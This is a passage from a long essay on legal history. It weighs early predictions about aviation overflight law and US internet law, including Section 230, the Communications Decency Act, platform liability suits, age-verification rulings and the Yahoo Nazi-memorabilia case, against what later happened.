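A plane moves, however, and the older cases did not quite cover that. *Civil Aviation* (Binzer, 1945) found no decision holding that it was wrong to pass through the air so high that the owner's use of the surface was unaffected. Balloonists had been crossing private land since 1783, but according to *Who Owns the Sky?* (Huebert, 2010), apparently nobody ever sued one just for passing overhead. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a New York court did hold a balloonist liable, but he had landed in Swan's vegetable garden, and more than 200 people had broken in after him.

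Some scholars doubt that the maxim was ever as strong as it sounded. Claeys, in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine*, cites an 1867 Pennsylvania case in which residents sued a flour mill over its coal smoke. The judge quoted the maxim but held that, in practice, people were entitled only to as much clean air as their health, comfort and property required. Claeys thinks judges could have dealt with aeroplanes in the same practical way, though he accepts that landowners, airlines and lawyers were uncertain about the law for a time.

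### Laws written ahead of the lawsuits

Stuart Banner, a law professor at UCLA, traced the debate in *Who Owns the Sky?* (2008), the book Huebert reviewed. Simoneau uses several examples from it to show how seriously people took the problem. A group of lawyers held a moot court, or practice trial, and decided that planes flying over private property were trespassing. A New Jersey judge put a large sign on his roof warning pilots to keep away, and another lawyer found this funny enough to include in a collection of anecdotes to tell juries. In 1919 a US senator introduced a bill to let landowners collect damages for aerial trespass.

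Pilots could hardly ask every landowner along a route for permission. Giving airlines eminent domain, the power to take property for public use by paying for it, would not have helped much either. *Aviation, 1903-1948* (DRE, 2022) explains that bad weather often forced pilots off their planned routes, so an airline could not know in advance whose airspace it would need to buy.

The American Bar Association's aviation committee wanted to amend the Constitution. According to Huebert, the committee doubted that Congress had the power to regulate flying nationwide, much as Justice Brown had doubted that Congress had power over pleasure drives. Binzer describes a proposed amendment with a different purpose, in which the people would give up their property rights in the air and let aircraft pass. Others thought an amendment unnecessary. A November headline in Aviation Week (1921) called the theory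 "fallacious".

Legal realists thought that the facts of a case often moved judges more than formal rules did. Huebert notes that they could simply predict that judges would change the rule when they saw what it would do to flying. In 1923 a Minnesota trial judge, J. C. Michael, ruled much as they expected. After a forced landing on his property, a landowner had asked for damages and a court order to keep aircraft from flying over it. Michael refused the order, writing that the maxim came from an age when nobody thought the upper air could be of practical use. Minnesota had no statute declaring a right of flight, but Binzer reports that Michael drew support from a state law setting a minimum height for flights over large cities, which implied that flying was lawful.

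Legislatures were already acting by then. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, had produced a Uniform State Law for Aeronautics, and the American Bar Association approved it in 1922. The Delaware General Assembly's version, *Uniform State Laws for Aeronautics* (March 1923), gave landowners the space above their land, "subject to the right of flight", in section 3. Section 4 made flight lawful unless the aircraft was so low that it interfered with the owner's existing use of the land or the space above it, or endangered people or property below.

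The drafters chose this wording to avoid a constitutional problem. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and legislators worried that opening the air to pilots would take it from landowners. Huebert explains that the drafters therefore treated the right of flight as one that had always existed. On that view, landowners had never had the right to keep pilots out, so the state did not have to compensate them.

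Section 5 made an aircraft's owner strictly liable for injuries and damage on the ground. Courts had refused to impose that rule on car owners in *Lewis v. Amorous* and similar cases. In 1911, Simeon Baldwin, a former judge who was then governor of Connecticut, had asked the bar association to support pilot examinations and bonds to pay for such damage. A committee turned him down because flying was not yet "a subject of general interest". That same year, he persuaded Connecticut's legislature to pass the country's first law regulating aviation.

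Simoneau reports that 12 of the 48 states had adopted the uniform law by 1930 and that 23 had enacted its airspace provisions by 1944. Illinois preferred its own law, which *Aircraft Law of Illinois* describes as radically different in design.

Congress passed its first aviation statute, the Air Commerce Act, in 1926, without waiting for a constitutional amendment. The Act provided for registering aircraft and rating pilots, and created a public right to fly through "navigable airspace", meaning the air above the minimum safe height that the Secretary of Commerce set. The Secretary chose 1,000 feet over the crowded parts of towns and 500 feet elsewhere, except during takeoff and landing.

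### The suits that did not come

The expected mass of lawsuits over ordinary flights never arrived, so the forecast that drew the most attention was a false alarm, unless it prompted statutes that stopped landowners from suing. Claeys does think that state and federal regulators had to displace the common law to protect airlines from trespass claims. An airline with regular routes and money to pay damages was certainly a more attractive defendant than a balloonist.

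But the balloonists had no statute to protect them, and people left them alone for over a century. Banner attributes this to neither side seeing anything wrong with the flights, whatever the maxim implied. Owners also had little to gain by suing, because courts usually awarded only a token sum for a harmless trespass. If the statutes had been preventing many claims, we would expect more suits in the many states that had not adopted the uniform law, at least before the federal Act of 1926. Michael's case came from one of those states, but it began with a plane on the ground.

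This test is weaker than it looks, because few planes were flying in those years. The United States had no scheduled air mail until 1918, and pilots on the first transcontinental service in 1920 navigated at night by bonfires. By the time flights were common, Congress had already declared the upper air open to aircraft. The lack of suits was probably due mostly to landowners' tolerance. The statutes may still have mattered to investors, who could not be sure that this tolerance would last. They also gave judges a convenient height for separating lawful flight from trespass.

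### Under the flight path

People who lived beside airfields did sue. One was Harry Worcester Smith, who owned Lordvale, a wooded estate of about 270 acres in Grafton, Massachusetts. In 1927 a company bought 92 acres next door for an airport. Its tenant, New England Aircraft, made about 400 flights from the field between the beginning of May and 18 July 1928. Planes taking off and landing crossed Smith's woods as low as 100 feet but rarely flew below 500 feet near the house.

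In *Smith v. New England Aircraft Company* (1930), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered the high and low flights separately. The plaintiffs had expressly declined to rely on the maxim and claimed only the air they might one day use. The judges assumed that ownership extended to a reasonable height, but held that the state could allow flights above 500 feet in the public interest. They thought the exception for take-offs and landings protected pilots from prosecution but gave them no right to cross Smith's land. They ruled that the low flights were trespasses because Smith was planting pine and spruce, and trees can grow taller than 100 feet, so a plane at that height was in space he could eventually occupy.

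The court still refused Smith an injunction. Nobody at Lordvale had suffered any fright or damage, and a passing truck made more noise than the planes did. The judges found no nuisance and said he could have recovered only nominal damages. In *Burnham v. Beverly Airways* (1942), where the plaintiffs' house and garden lay under the flight path, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court again found no nuisance, but it ordered an end to the low flights, except in emergencies.

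Other courts disagreed about how much of the lower air belonged to the landowner. In an Ohio case about a planned airport at Richmond Heights, federal judges gave the owners rights in the lower air but not the upper. In *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936), a federal appeals court in the West held that planes that often crossed the land below 100 feet were not trespassing, because the owners were not using that space. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

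John Eubank, who wrote on aviation law, described how such quarrels would start in the *Dickinson Law Review* in January 1930. He observed that nobody objected to an occasional plane and that whole families would rush outside to wave, but he warned that this friendliness might turn to "open hostility" once planes were numerous enough to be a nuisance. He was right about the harm and broadly right about when people would begin to object. But the defendants in Smith's case had learned of Smith's objections in May 1928, so Eubank was partly describing a change that had already begun.

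His prediction closely fits *United States v. Causby* (1946). Thomas Causby and his wife bought a small property near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1934, and raised chickens there. Private planes flew over for eight years and disturbed the family somewhat. In 1942 the Army began using the airport for heavy bombers and fighters. The approved glide path passed 67 feet above the house, and some planes came low enough to blow old leaves off the trees. Up to ten chickens a day died by flying into the walls, and about 150 died in all. The Causbys gave up the business and often could not sleep.

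They sued the government for taking their property because the Court of Claims could not hear an ordinary nuisance claim against it. They asked for $7,035, and the court awarded $2,000. On appeal, the government argued that the planes had been in navigable airspace, where Congress had given everyone the right to fly. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice William Douglas wrote that a glide path was not the same as a minimum safe altitude, so Congress had not opened that air to the public. Flights over private land were a taking if they were so low and frequent that they directly interfered with the owner's use of the land. The justices sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established whether the Army's use would be permanent.

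Douglas also said that the maxim had "no place in the modern world". By then, 43 years after the first flight, hardly any lawyer defended the literal rule. But he added that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, and did not say how high those went. That question came up again when drones began flying low over homes. Smithsonian Magazine reports that his colleagues had expected a narrower opinion, and Banner suspects that Douglas was thinking about the subject for the first time.

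The drafters of the uniform law deserve some credit for foreseeing this dispute. North Carolina had adopted their exception for low flights that interfered with the use of land, and Douglas cited it in support of his decision. Lawyers could also have learned from a 1912 French case, in which a court held aviators liable for frightening animals and workmen by flying low. Still, few American forecasters gave noise near airfields as much attention as they gave the maxim. In 1932 *Airspace Ownership*, an address to Florida lawyers, called the conflict "perhaps the most difficult problem" facing the industry. Tennyson, who in 1842 imagined the heavens filling with commerce, missed it too, and *Landowners’ Rights in the Air Age* suggests that mentioning complaints from the people below would have improved his forecast.

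The number of reported cases probably understates the trouble. In another review of Banner's book, Air University Press' *Who Owns the Sky?*, David Mets writes that most owners who complained of nuisance lost, but that the disputes led developers to build many airports far from city centres. Some people may have escaped the noise because others had complained.

Two judges thought the courts should leave the problem to time or to Congress. In the Court of Claims, Judge Madden argued that chickens would have to get used to planes, as farm animals had got used to trains and tractors. Huddy had said much the same about horses and cars. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the Supreme Court, expected larger planes to disturb people more and more, and wanted Congress to be free to decide how to respond. Black's forecast was more accurate than Madden's. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Court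 applied *Causby* to a county that owned an airport near Pittsburgh, and held that the county had to pay a homeowner under the flight path.

### Bombs from balloons

Governments had also agreed in 1899 and 1907 to ban dropping weapons from balloons, before the practice became common. George Davis, the US Army's chief legal officer, wrote that the practice did not yet exist but threatened humanity enough to justify banning it in advance. The delegates had correctly foreseen one of the worst harms that aircraft would do.

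The ban failed in the First World War, when countries bombed one another and defended their own skies, although it had been a better forecast of harm than the warnings about trespass. The uniform law had allowed what pilots were already doing and most landowners already accepted, whereas the weapons ban required armies at war to give up an advantage.

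## The internet: harmful speech and who answers for it

In February 1996 the US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to let indecent material reach children online. The same statute included Section 230, which protected online services against lawsuits over what their users wrote. Congress based each provision on a forecast of what would go wrong if it did nothing.

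### Pornography and the home computer

Senator James Exon of Nebraska proposed the ban, and the Senate approved it 84 to 16 in June 1995. Twelve days later Senator Charles Grassley, who had his own bill, gave a speech that appears in the Congressional Record as *Cyberporn* (1995), and he had a Time magazine article on the subject printed with it. The article relied on a study by a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, and critics soon found serious flaws in the study. Most of the pictures in it came from adult bulletin boards that charged for access, so they showed little about what a child might find by accident.

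In the House, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an alternative. The Congressional Record (1995) shows that when the House debated it on 4 August, nobody claimed the time reserved for opponents, so Wyden asked for it. Cox doubted that federal officials could act fast enough to protect his two children, and Wyden brought filtering software onto the floor to show that parents could already buy it. Wyden predicted that the Senate's attempt to define indecency would cause "a flood of legal challenges" while children went unprotected. An editorial in The Orange County Register (1995) argued that Exon's ban could have encouraged online services to stop looking for solutions.

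Cox and Wyden were also worried about the courts, which seemed to have started punishing services for moderating what their users wrote.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

Their worry came from two New York cases about defamation, meaning false statements that damage someone's reputation. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is liable as its publisher, much as if it had written the letter itself. A news-stand that sells the paper is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know what the letter said. Judges had to decide whether an online service was more like the newspaper or the news-stand.

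CompuServe charged subscribers for access to databases and discussion forums. It hired one firm to run its journalism forum, and that firm arranged for another to supply a daily newsletter, *Rumorville*. In 1990 *Rumorville* allegedly called a rival newsletter a "start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued CompuServe. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge found that CompuServe had no chance to read *Rumorville* before its publisher uploaded it. He compared the service to an electronic library, with no more editorial control than a news-stand. CompuServe could therefore be liable only if it knew or should have known about the statements, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did.

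Prodigy, a competitor, marketed itself to families. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its Money Talk board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. Prodigy replied that it could not edit some 60,000 messages a day. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state trial judge noted that Prodigy had issued content guidelines, used software to screen out offensive language and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. He held that this control made Prodigy a publisher.

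A service that did not review posts was now safer from liability than one that tried to remove offensive material. Cox told the House this was "backward". He also said the remarks about Stratton Oakmont "apparently were untrue", but the firm's two leading figures later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user's remarks evidently had some basis. In a 2020 essay on the origins of Section 230, Cox recalled reading about the Prodigy ruling on a flight to Washington and deciding that Congress had to reverse it.

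The forecast that services would give up moderating is best graded "unknown", because Congress acted within nine months. *Stratton Oakmont* was only a trial judge's decision, and in 1999 New York's highest court took a more lenient view in *Lunney v. Prodigy*, a case about an impostor who had sent vulgar messages in a teenage boy's name. Without relying on Section 230, the court compared Prodigy's handling of e-mail to a telephone company's handling of calls, and held that screening some messages did not make Prodigy the publisher of all the others. The New York courts might therefore have corrected the problem without Congress, but services would have faced the risk for four more years.

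### The ban in court

Negotiators from the two chambers kept both proposals. Under the final Act, a person could go to prison for up to two years for knowingly sending indecent material to someone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" material where a child could see it. The Act gave a defence to anyone who had checked ages with a credit card or an adult access code, or had taken other effective steps to keep children out.

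The American Civil Liberties Union sued on the day President Clinton signed the Act. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material but left Section 230 in place. The definitions caused trouble, as Wyden had expected, because the justices thought that a person discussing birth control or prison rape could not be sure of staying within the law.

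The Court also relied on the trial findings of three federal judges in Philadelphia. The judges had found that there was no effective way to learn a person's age in e-mail, newsgroups or chat rooms. A website could ask for a credit card, but that would shut out adults who had none, and many non-commercial sites could not afford the checks. The judges also found that reasonably effective filtering software would "soon be widely available", which was nearly the same forecast that Cox and Wyden had made on the House floor. The justices cited this finding as a reason to think that parents could protect children without a law that restricted adults' speech.

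*Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, explains that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought such a law might be acceptable later, if technology made it feasible to divide the internet into zones. In 1998, without waiting for such technology, Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial web pages and material "harmful to minors". The Supreme Court kept it blocked in 2004, again because filters seemed likely to work at least as well, and the law never took effect.

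### Zeran and the T-shirts

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The section does not affect federal criminal law or copyright law, and Congress wrote separate rules for copyright. It also does not mention distributors, so a lawyer in 1996 could reasonably have argued that a service was still liable if it left a defamatory message up after a complaint.

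Kenneth Zeran made that argument. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the bombing. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it. He complained to AOL, which took the message down, but similar ones appeared, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He ran his business on that number, so he could not easily change it. He never found out who had written the messages, so he sued AOL for removing them too slowly and failing to block new ones.

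In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled for AOL. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor who keeps circulating a statement after a warning is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected distributors too. He added that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would have to investigate an enormous number of complaints and would find it easiest to delete whatever anyone objected to.

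The House debate gives some support to each side. Cox approved of the result in CompuServe's case, which CompuServe had won as a distributor. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas argued along similar lines that courts had read Section 230 too broadly. But Representative Bob Goodlatte told the House in 1995 that no service could take responsibility for editing thousands of pages a day, which is close to Wilkinson's point. Other courts mostly followed *Zeran*. Wilkinson wrote his opinion before Google was a company and more than six years before Facebook existed.

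### Harassment and trafficking

The sponsors' text addressed harassment by calling for vigorous enforcement of the criminal laws against "stalking, and harassment by means of computer". They expected prosecutors to pursue the harasser, but victims often wanted the service to stop him, or could not identify him.

In 2016 a former boyfriend of Matthew Herrick began impersonating him on Grindr, a dating app, and about 1,100 men came to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick knew who was responsible, and he and others complained to the company about 100 times. He argued that Grindr was a defective product because it had no way to block an abusive user, but a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Section 230 protected the company. Congress has since partly adopted the approach that *Zeran* rejected. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms, within 48 hours of a valid request,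 to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent. The act leaves enforcement against platforms to the Federal Trade Commission, so someone in Herrick's position could not sue a platform under it.

The failure to foresee sex trafficking was clearer. Nobody who spoke about the Cox-Wyden amendment on 4 August mentioned it. By the 2010s traffickers were advertising children on Backpage, a classified advertising site. Three young women whom traffickers had sold through the site as minors sued its owners. They alleged that the site's rules were designed to help traffickers avoid detection, for example by allowing anonymous payment. In 2016 a federal appeals court dismissed the case under Section 230 and said any remedy would have to come from legislation.

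Congress responded in April 2018 with a statute known as FOSTA. It allowed more civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website to promote prostitution. Wyden was one of two senators who voted against it. Five days before the president signed it, federal agents shut down Backpage using laws that Section 230 had never restricted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. Victims have also had difficulty suing websites. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that victims suing Reddit had to show that the company itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

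### Recommendations

Cox predicted in 1995 that people would soon be able to "tailor what we see to our own tastes". He was right about the tailoring, but he expected users to do it themselves, with software they controlled. On the largest platforms, the company's algorithm now does most of the tailoring by predicting what will hold each person's attention.

That raised a question the CompuServe and Prodigy judges had not faced. If a platform picks out a user's harmful video and shows it to someone who never asked for it, is the plaintiff suing over the video or over the platform's choice to show it?

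The Supreme Court had a chance to answer in 2023. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, had died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Cox and Wyden filed a brief supporting YouTube's owner, Google. They wrote that modern recommendation systems descended from the methods of selecting content that Congress had meant to protect. Their account is useful evidence, but they gave it 27 years after the Act passed, during a dispute over its meaning, and the 1995 debate contains nothing that specific.

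At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Elena Kagan remarked that she and her colleagues were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet". The Court avoided the question by first deciding a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding terrorism. The Court unanimously held that the relatives had not shown that the companies knowingly helped with the attack. It reasoned that the algorithms matched material with users regardless of its content, and that failing to remove Islamic State's posts was too remote from the shooting. The Court then said that the Gonzalez family's claims seemed to fail for the same reason, so it did not need to interpret Section 230.

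Lower courts have since disagreed. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed much of her mother's case to go ahead. A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression. The judges reasoned from this that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression rather than information provided by someone else, so Section 230 did not apply.

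This argument may be too broad. Prodigy also made choices about what its subscribers saw, and Section 230's sponsors intended it largely to protect those choices. The appeals court that decided *Zeran* took roughly this view in February 2025, when it ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, in a suit by the daughter of a man murdered in a racist attack on a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The court held that arranging and promoting posts was part of publishing them. The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict.

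### Suing over the design

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid the question by suing platforms as makers of defective products. In 1909, Huddy similarly expected injured motorists to blame the manufacturer. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which arose from a 2017 crash in Wisconsin. Three young men died when their car ran off the road at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had used a Snapchat feature that displayed his speed. The Ninth Circuit let two of the families sue. Their claim concerned a feature Snap had built and did not depend on anything users posted.

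Thousands of suits now claim that social media companies designed their products to be addictive to children. The first to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that her lawyers dealt with Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay, which starts another video without the viewer choosing it. They argued that these features led to longer and less intentional use. After a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

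Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) dates that verdict to 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about harm to children. Kitson's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) puts the penalties in the New Mexico case at $942 million.

The Los Angeles judge denied a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July. Their best argument is probably that autoplay would hurt nobody if the videos were dull, so a claim about autoplay is really a claim about other people's videos. The plaintiffs can reply that a company decides how often to send notifications, or whether a feed ends, without looking at any particular post. The jury accepted the plaintiffs' theory, but an appeals court has yet to review whether the law supports it.

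There has been no second verdict in Los Angeles. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the case due for trial in August, and the plaintiff then dropped her remaining claims against Meta. Settlements also averted a trial planned for November, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Kitson notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Settlements also leave few decisions against which to check institutions' predictions.

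More cases are pending in the federal courts: over 3,000 according to the Straits Times' *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026), and 2,400 according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit turned down Meta's request to stop them before trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges had no power to hear the appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give a company immunity from suit. Stanciuc stresses that the judges did not decide whether the defence would succeed. The ruling still matters because much of Section 230's value to a defendant lies in ending a case before it becomes expensive.

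Days later, a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of hiding features that addicted children and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Both claims concern Meta's own conduct, so Section 230 is a weaker defense against them. Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company settled with 47 states in the trial's second week, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified. Meta had said in a court filing that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives the settlement total as a maximum, while Kitson puts it at more than $18 billion. Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and introduce "robust" age checks.

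Some plaintiffs have lost. In November a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Courts appear more receptive to claims from children who say an app harmed them than to claims from schools over the costs they say they bore for many such children.

Nobody in the 1995 debate foresaw these disputes. Cox came closest to the subject, but he wanted to limit use. He hoped technology would make it possible to "price ration usage on the Internet", so that more people could use it without overcrowding. He was talking about network traffic, at a time when customers paid for online services, often by the hour. Companies that earn their money from advertising, by contrast, have good reason to keep people online. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director,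 told the Oakland jury that the company makes no money from a person who has stepped away.

### The return of age checks

Exon's aim in the 1996 Act, to keep online sexual material away from minors, has recently fared better in court. In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that their visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or with records such as a mortgage. The pornography industry's trade association challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

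Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and may enforce this by ordinary means such as asking for proof of age. He found that the law burdens adults' rights only incidentally, because they may still see the material. The Court therefore applied a less demanding test than it had used in 1997 and 2004, and upheld the law. The ruling called such material "partially protected speech", a new term discussed in a commentary linked from *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE. Kagan, dissenting, wanted to keep the stricter test, though she thought the Texas law might satisfy it.

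Exon was right that children would find pornography online, and he was early about age checks. Thomas wrote that the internet had changed a great deal since the older cases, and pointed to smartphones and streaming video. Websites could also now buy age checks from specialist companies. But technology explains only part of the change, because the Court also chose a test that is easier for a law to pass. Much of Exon's ban would probably still fail. It threatened people with prison for "indecent" messages in e-mail and chat rooms, and Thomas distinguished *Reno* partly because the 1996 Act had banned speech between adults. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 was much closer to the Texas law, so its drafters have a better claim than Exon to have been early, although the Act never took effect and so did not protect children in the meantime.

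The rival forecast, that filters would make such laws unnecessary, looks weaker than it did in 1997, and more than 20 states have decided that filters are not enough. Wyden and the Philadelphia judges correctly predicted that filters would become widely available, but they were thinking of a family computer that a parent could set up once, and children now carry their own devices.

### A success, or a rule made too soon?

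Section 230's defenders see it as one of the most successful laws Congress has written for a new technology. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff called his 2019 history of it *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. Defenders argue that sites that depend on what strangers write, from Wikipedia to small hobby forums, could not have survived if every angry reader could take them to trial. The protection helps small sites most, because a large company can afford to defend itself. It also let services delete abuse without becoming liable for what they missed, which was Cox's original aim.

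Experience with copyright suggests that a somewhat narrower Section 230 would not have stopped large platforms from developing, so the industry's growth does not prove that it needed such broad protection. In 1998 Congress chose a rule that generally required services to remove copyrighted material after a valid complaint, and YouTube became enormous while following it. Copyright owners did send so many complaints, some of them mistaken, that Wilkinson's fear of careless deletion looks reasonable.

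Critics answer that Congress settled the rule before anyone knew what it would cover. The speakers in 1995 talked about bulletin boards and a service with two million subscribers. They pictured a company that passed messages along and perhaps removed the worst of them, and Representative Zoe Lofgren compared it to a postman delivering a plain brown envelope. That was a fair description of CompuServe. A company that studies each reader and chooses what to show them next does something different, and courts have spent years working out whether the same wording applies to it.

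The critics have a stronger case against making the rule permanent than against adopting it. Congress had a real ruling to correct in 1995, and the sponsors, if anything, underestimated how much material services would have to handle. *Zeran* then extended the protection to services that knew about the harm, which the text had not clearly required. Representative Edward Markey, a supporter, said during the debate that telephone and cable might one day merge with the internet, and that Congress should be able to look at the rules again "down the line". He was objecting to a clause that barred the Federal Communications Commission from regulating the internet. The negotiators dropped that clause, but they gave Section 230 no expiry date and did not schedule a review.

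## The internet: borders and copying

President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, responded the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty over the internet and no means of enforcement that its users had reason to fear. Lawyers at the time were asking whether states could apply their laws to the internet and whether it needed new ones.

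### Five forecasts

Much of Barlow's declaration is a manifesto that can't be checked against later events, but it contains at least two forecasts. He wrote that the "guard posts" that China, Germany, Singapore and other countries were putting up at the frontiers of cyberspace would work only for a short time. He also thought that legal ideas about property would not apply where anyone could copy anything at no cost.

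In *Law And Borders*, a law review article, Johnson and Post (1996) reached a similar conclusion about national borders. Online messages cost about the same to send across the world as across the street, and the people exchanging them often did not know each other's location. Efforts to control information at national borders were therefore "likely to prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in world trade. Filters would probably fail too, because a determined user could make his connection appear to come from somewhere else. Minnesota was already claiming jurisdiction over a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could reach it. On that reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American sites, and every site would have to obey every country's law. Johnson and Post expected users and system operators to develop their own rules, and wanted courts to defer to those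 rules as they do to the internal rules of churches and clubs.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, told a conference on cyberspace law that "the law of cyberspace" made as much sense as "the law of the horse". People sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but a lawyer learns more about those disputes by studying sales, licensing and injuries in general. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) advised lawyers to develop sound intellectual property law and then apply it to computer networks. He made several predictions, though he called his own predictions "worthless". He thought existing property rules already covered most online behaviour, that courts would enforce standard-form contracts, and that China would have to follow the international consensus if it wanted access to the network. He also doubted that Congress needed a new law against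 tampering with copy protection.

In 1998 the law professor Jack Goldsmith replied to the wider debate in *Against Cyberanarchy*. He argued that an online dispute still involves people in one country harming people in another. A state can generally enforce its law only against people who are present or have assets there, people it can extradite, and people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment. Most users therefore had little to fear from foreign law. But a state could control much foreign material by putting pressure on local access providers and users. Goldsmith expected filters to improve, and he did not think they had to be perfect, since making forbidden material harder to get would reduce its use. He predicted that website owners would end up in the same position as newspaper publishers, who are liable wherever they distribute their papers.

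In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) objected that people who thought the internet was beyond regulation assumed that its design was fixed or that governments could not change it. Law, social norms, prices and architecture all constrain what people do, and online the architecture is software and hardware. A government could change people's behaviour by changing the code. Congress could, for instance, make browser companies add a "kids-mode" that signalled to websites that a visitor was a minor. Lessig worried more about what private companies might do with code. Publishers could use it to control how many times a buyer could read a book, and whether the buyer could lend it or copy out a passage. Copyright law allows some quotation and parody under the fair use doctrine, but programmers had no particular reason to allow them in their code.

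### Nazi memorabilia in Paris

In April 2000 a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo in Paris because its American auction site offered Nazi memorabilia, which is illegal to display in France. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States and that it could not reliably keep French visitors out.

Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez asked three experts whether Yahoo could identify its French visitors. French access providers told them that about 80% of their connections carried an address identifiable as French, and a survey had found that these providers served 87% of home users, so roughly 70% of home users could be identified. Some of the gaps were large. AOL's French customers, for example, all appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought that Yahoo could identify almost 90% if it also asked doubtful visitors to declare their nationality. The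 third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, pointed out that people could lie about their nationality. He also wondered why a French order should require users in other countries to declare theirs.

In its *Interim Court Order* (2000), the County Court of Paris gave Yahoo three months to block French users. If Yahoo missed the deadline, it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day. Gomez noted that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors it took to be in France. Yahoo would also know where a buyer wanted a purchase delivered.

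Early in 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions everywhere, though it denied that the French order was the reason. It had also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable, and the trial judge agreed that enforcing it would violate the First Amendment. In *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ordered the suit dismissed without deciding that question. Three of the eleven judges thought the dispute was not ready for decision and three others thought the California court had no power over the French groups, which together made a majority for dismissal. The French court never imposed a penalty.

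Goldsmith had described this kind of case fairly well, including the imperfect filter. The case also gave Johnson and Post some support, because Americans could no longer hold auctions that were legal in America. Something similar had happened in December 1995, when Bavarian prosecutors threatened CompuServe over pornography in its discussion groups. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Five years later, Yahoo could have blocked the auctions for most users in France and kept them open to everyone else.

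### Borders return

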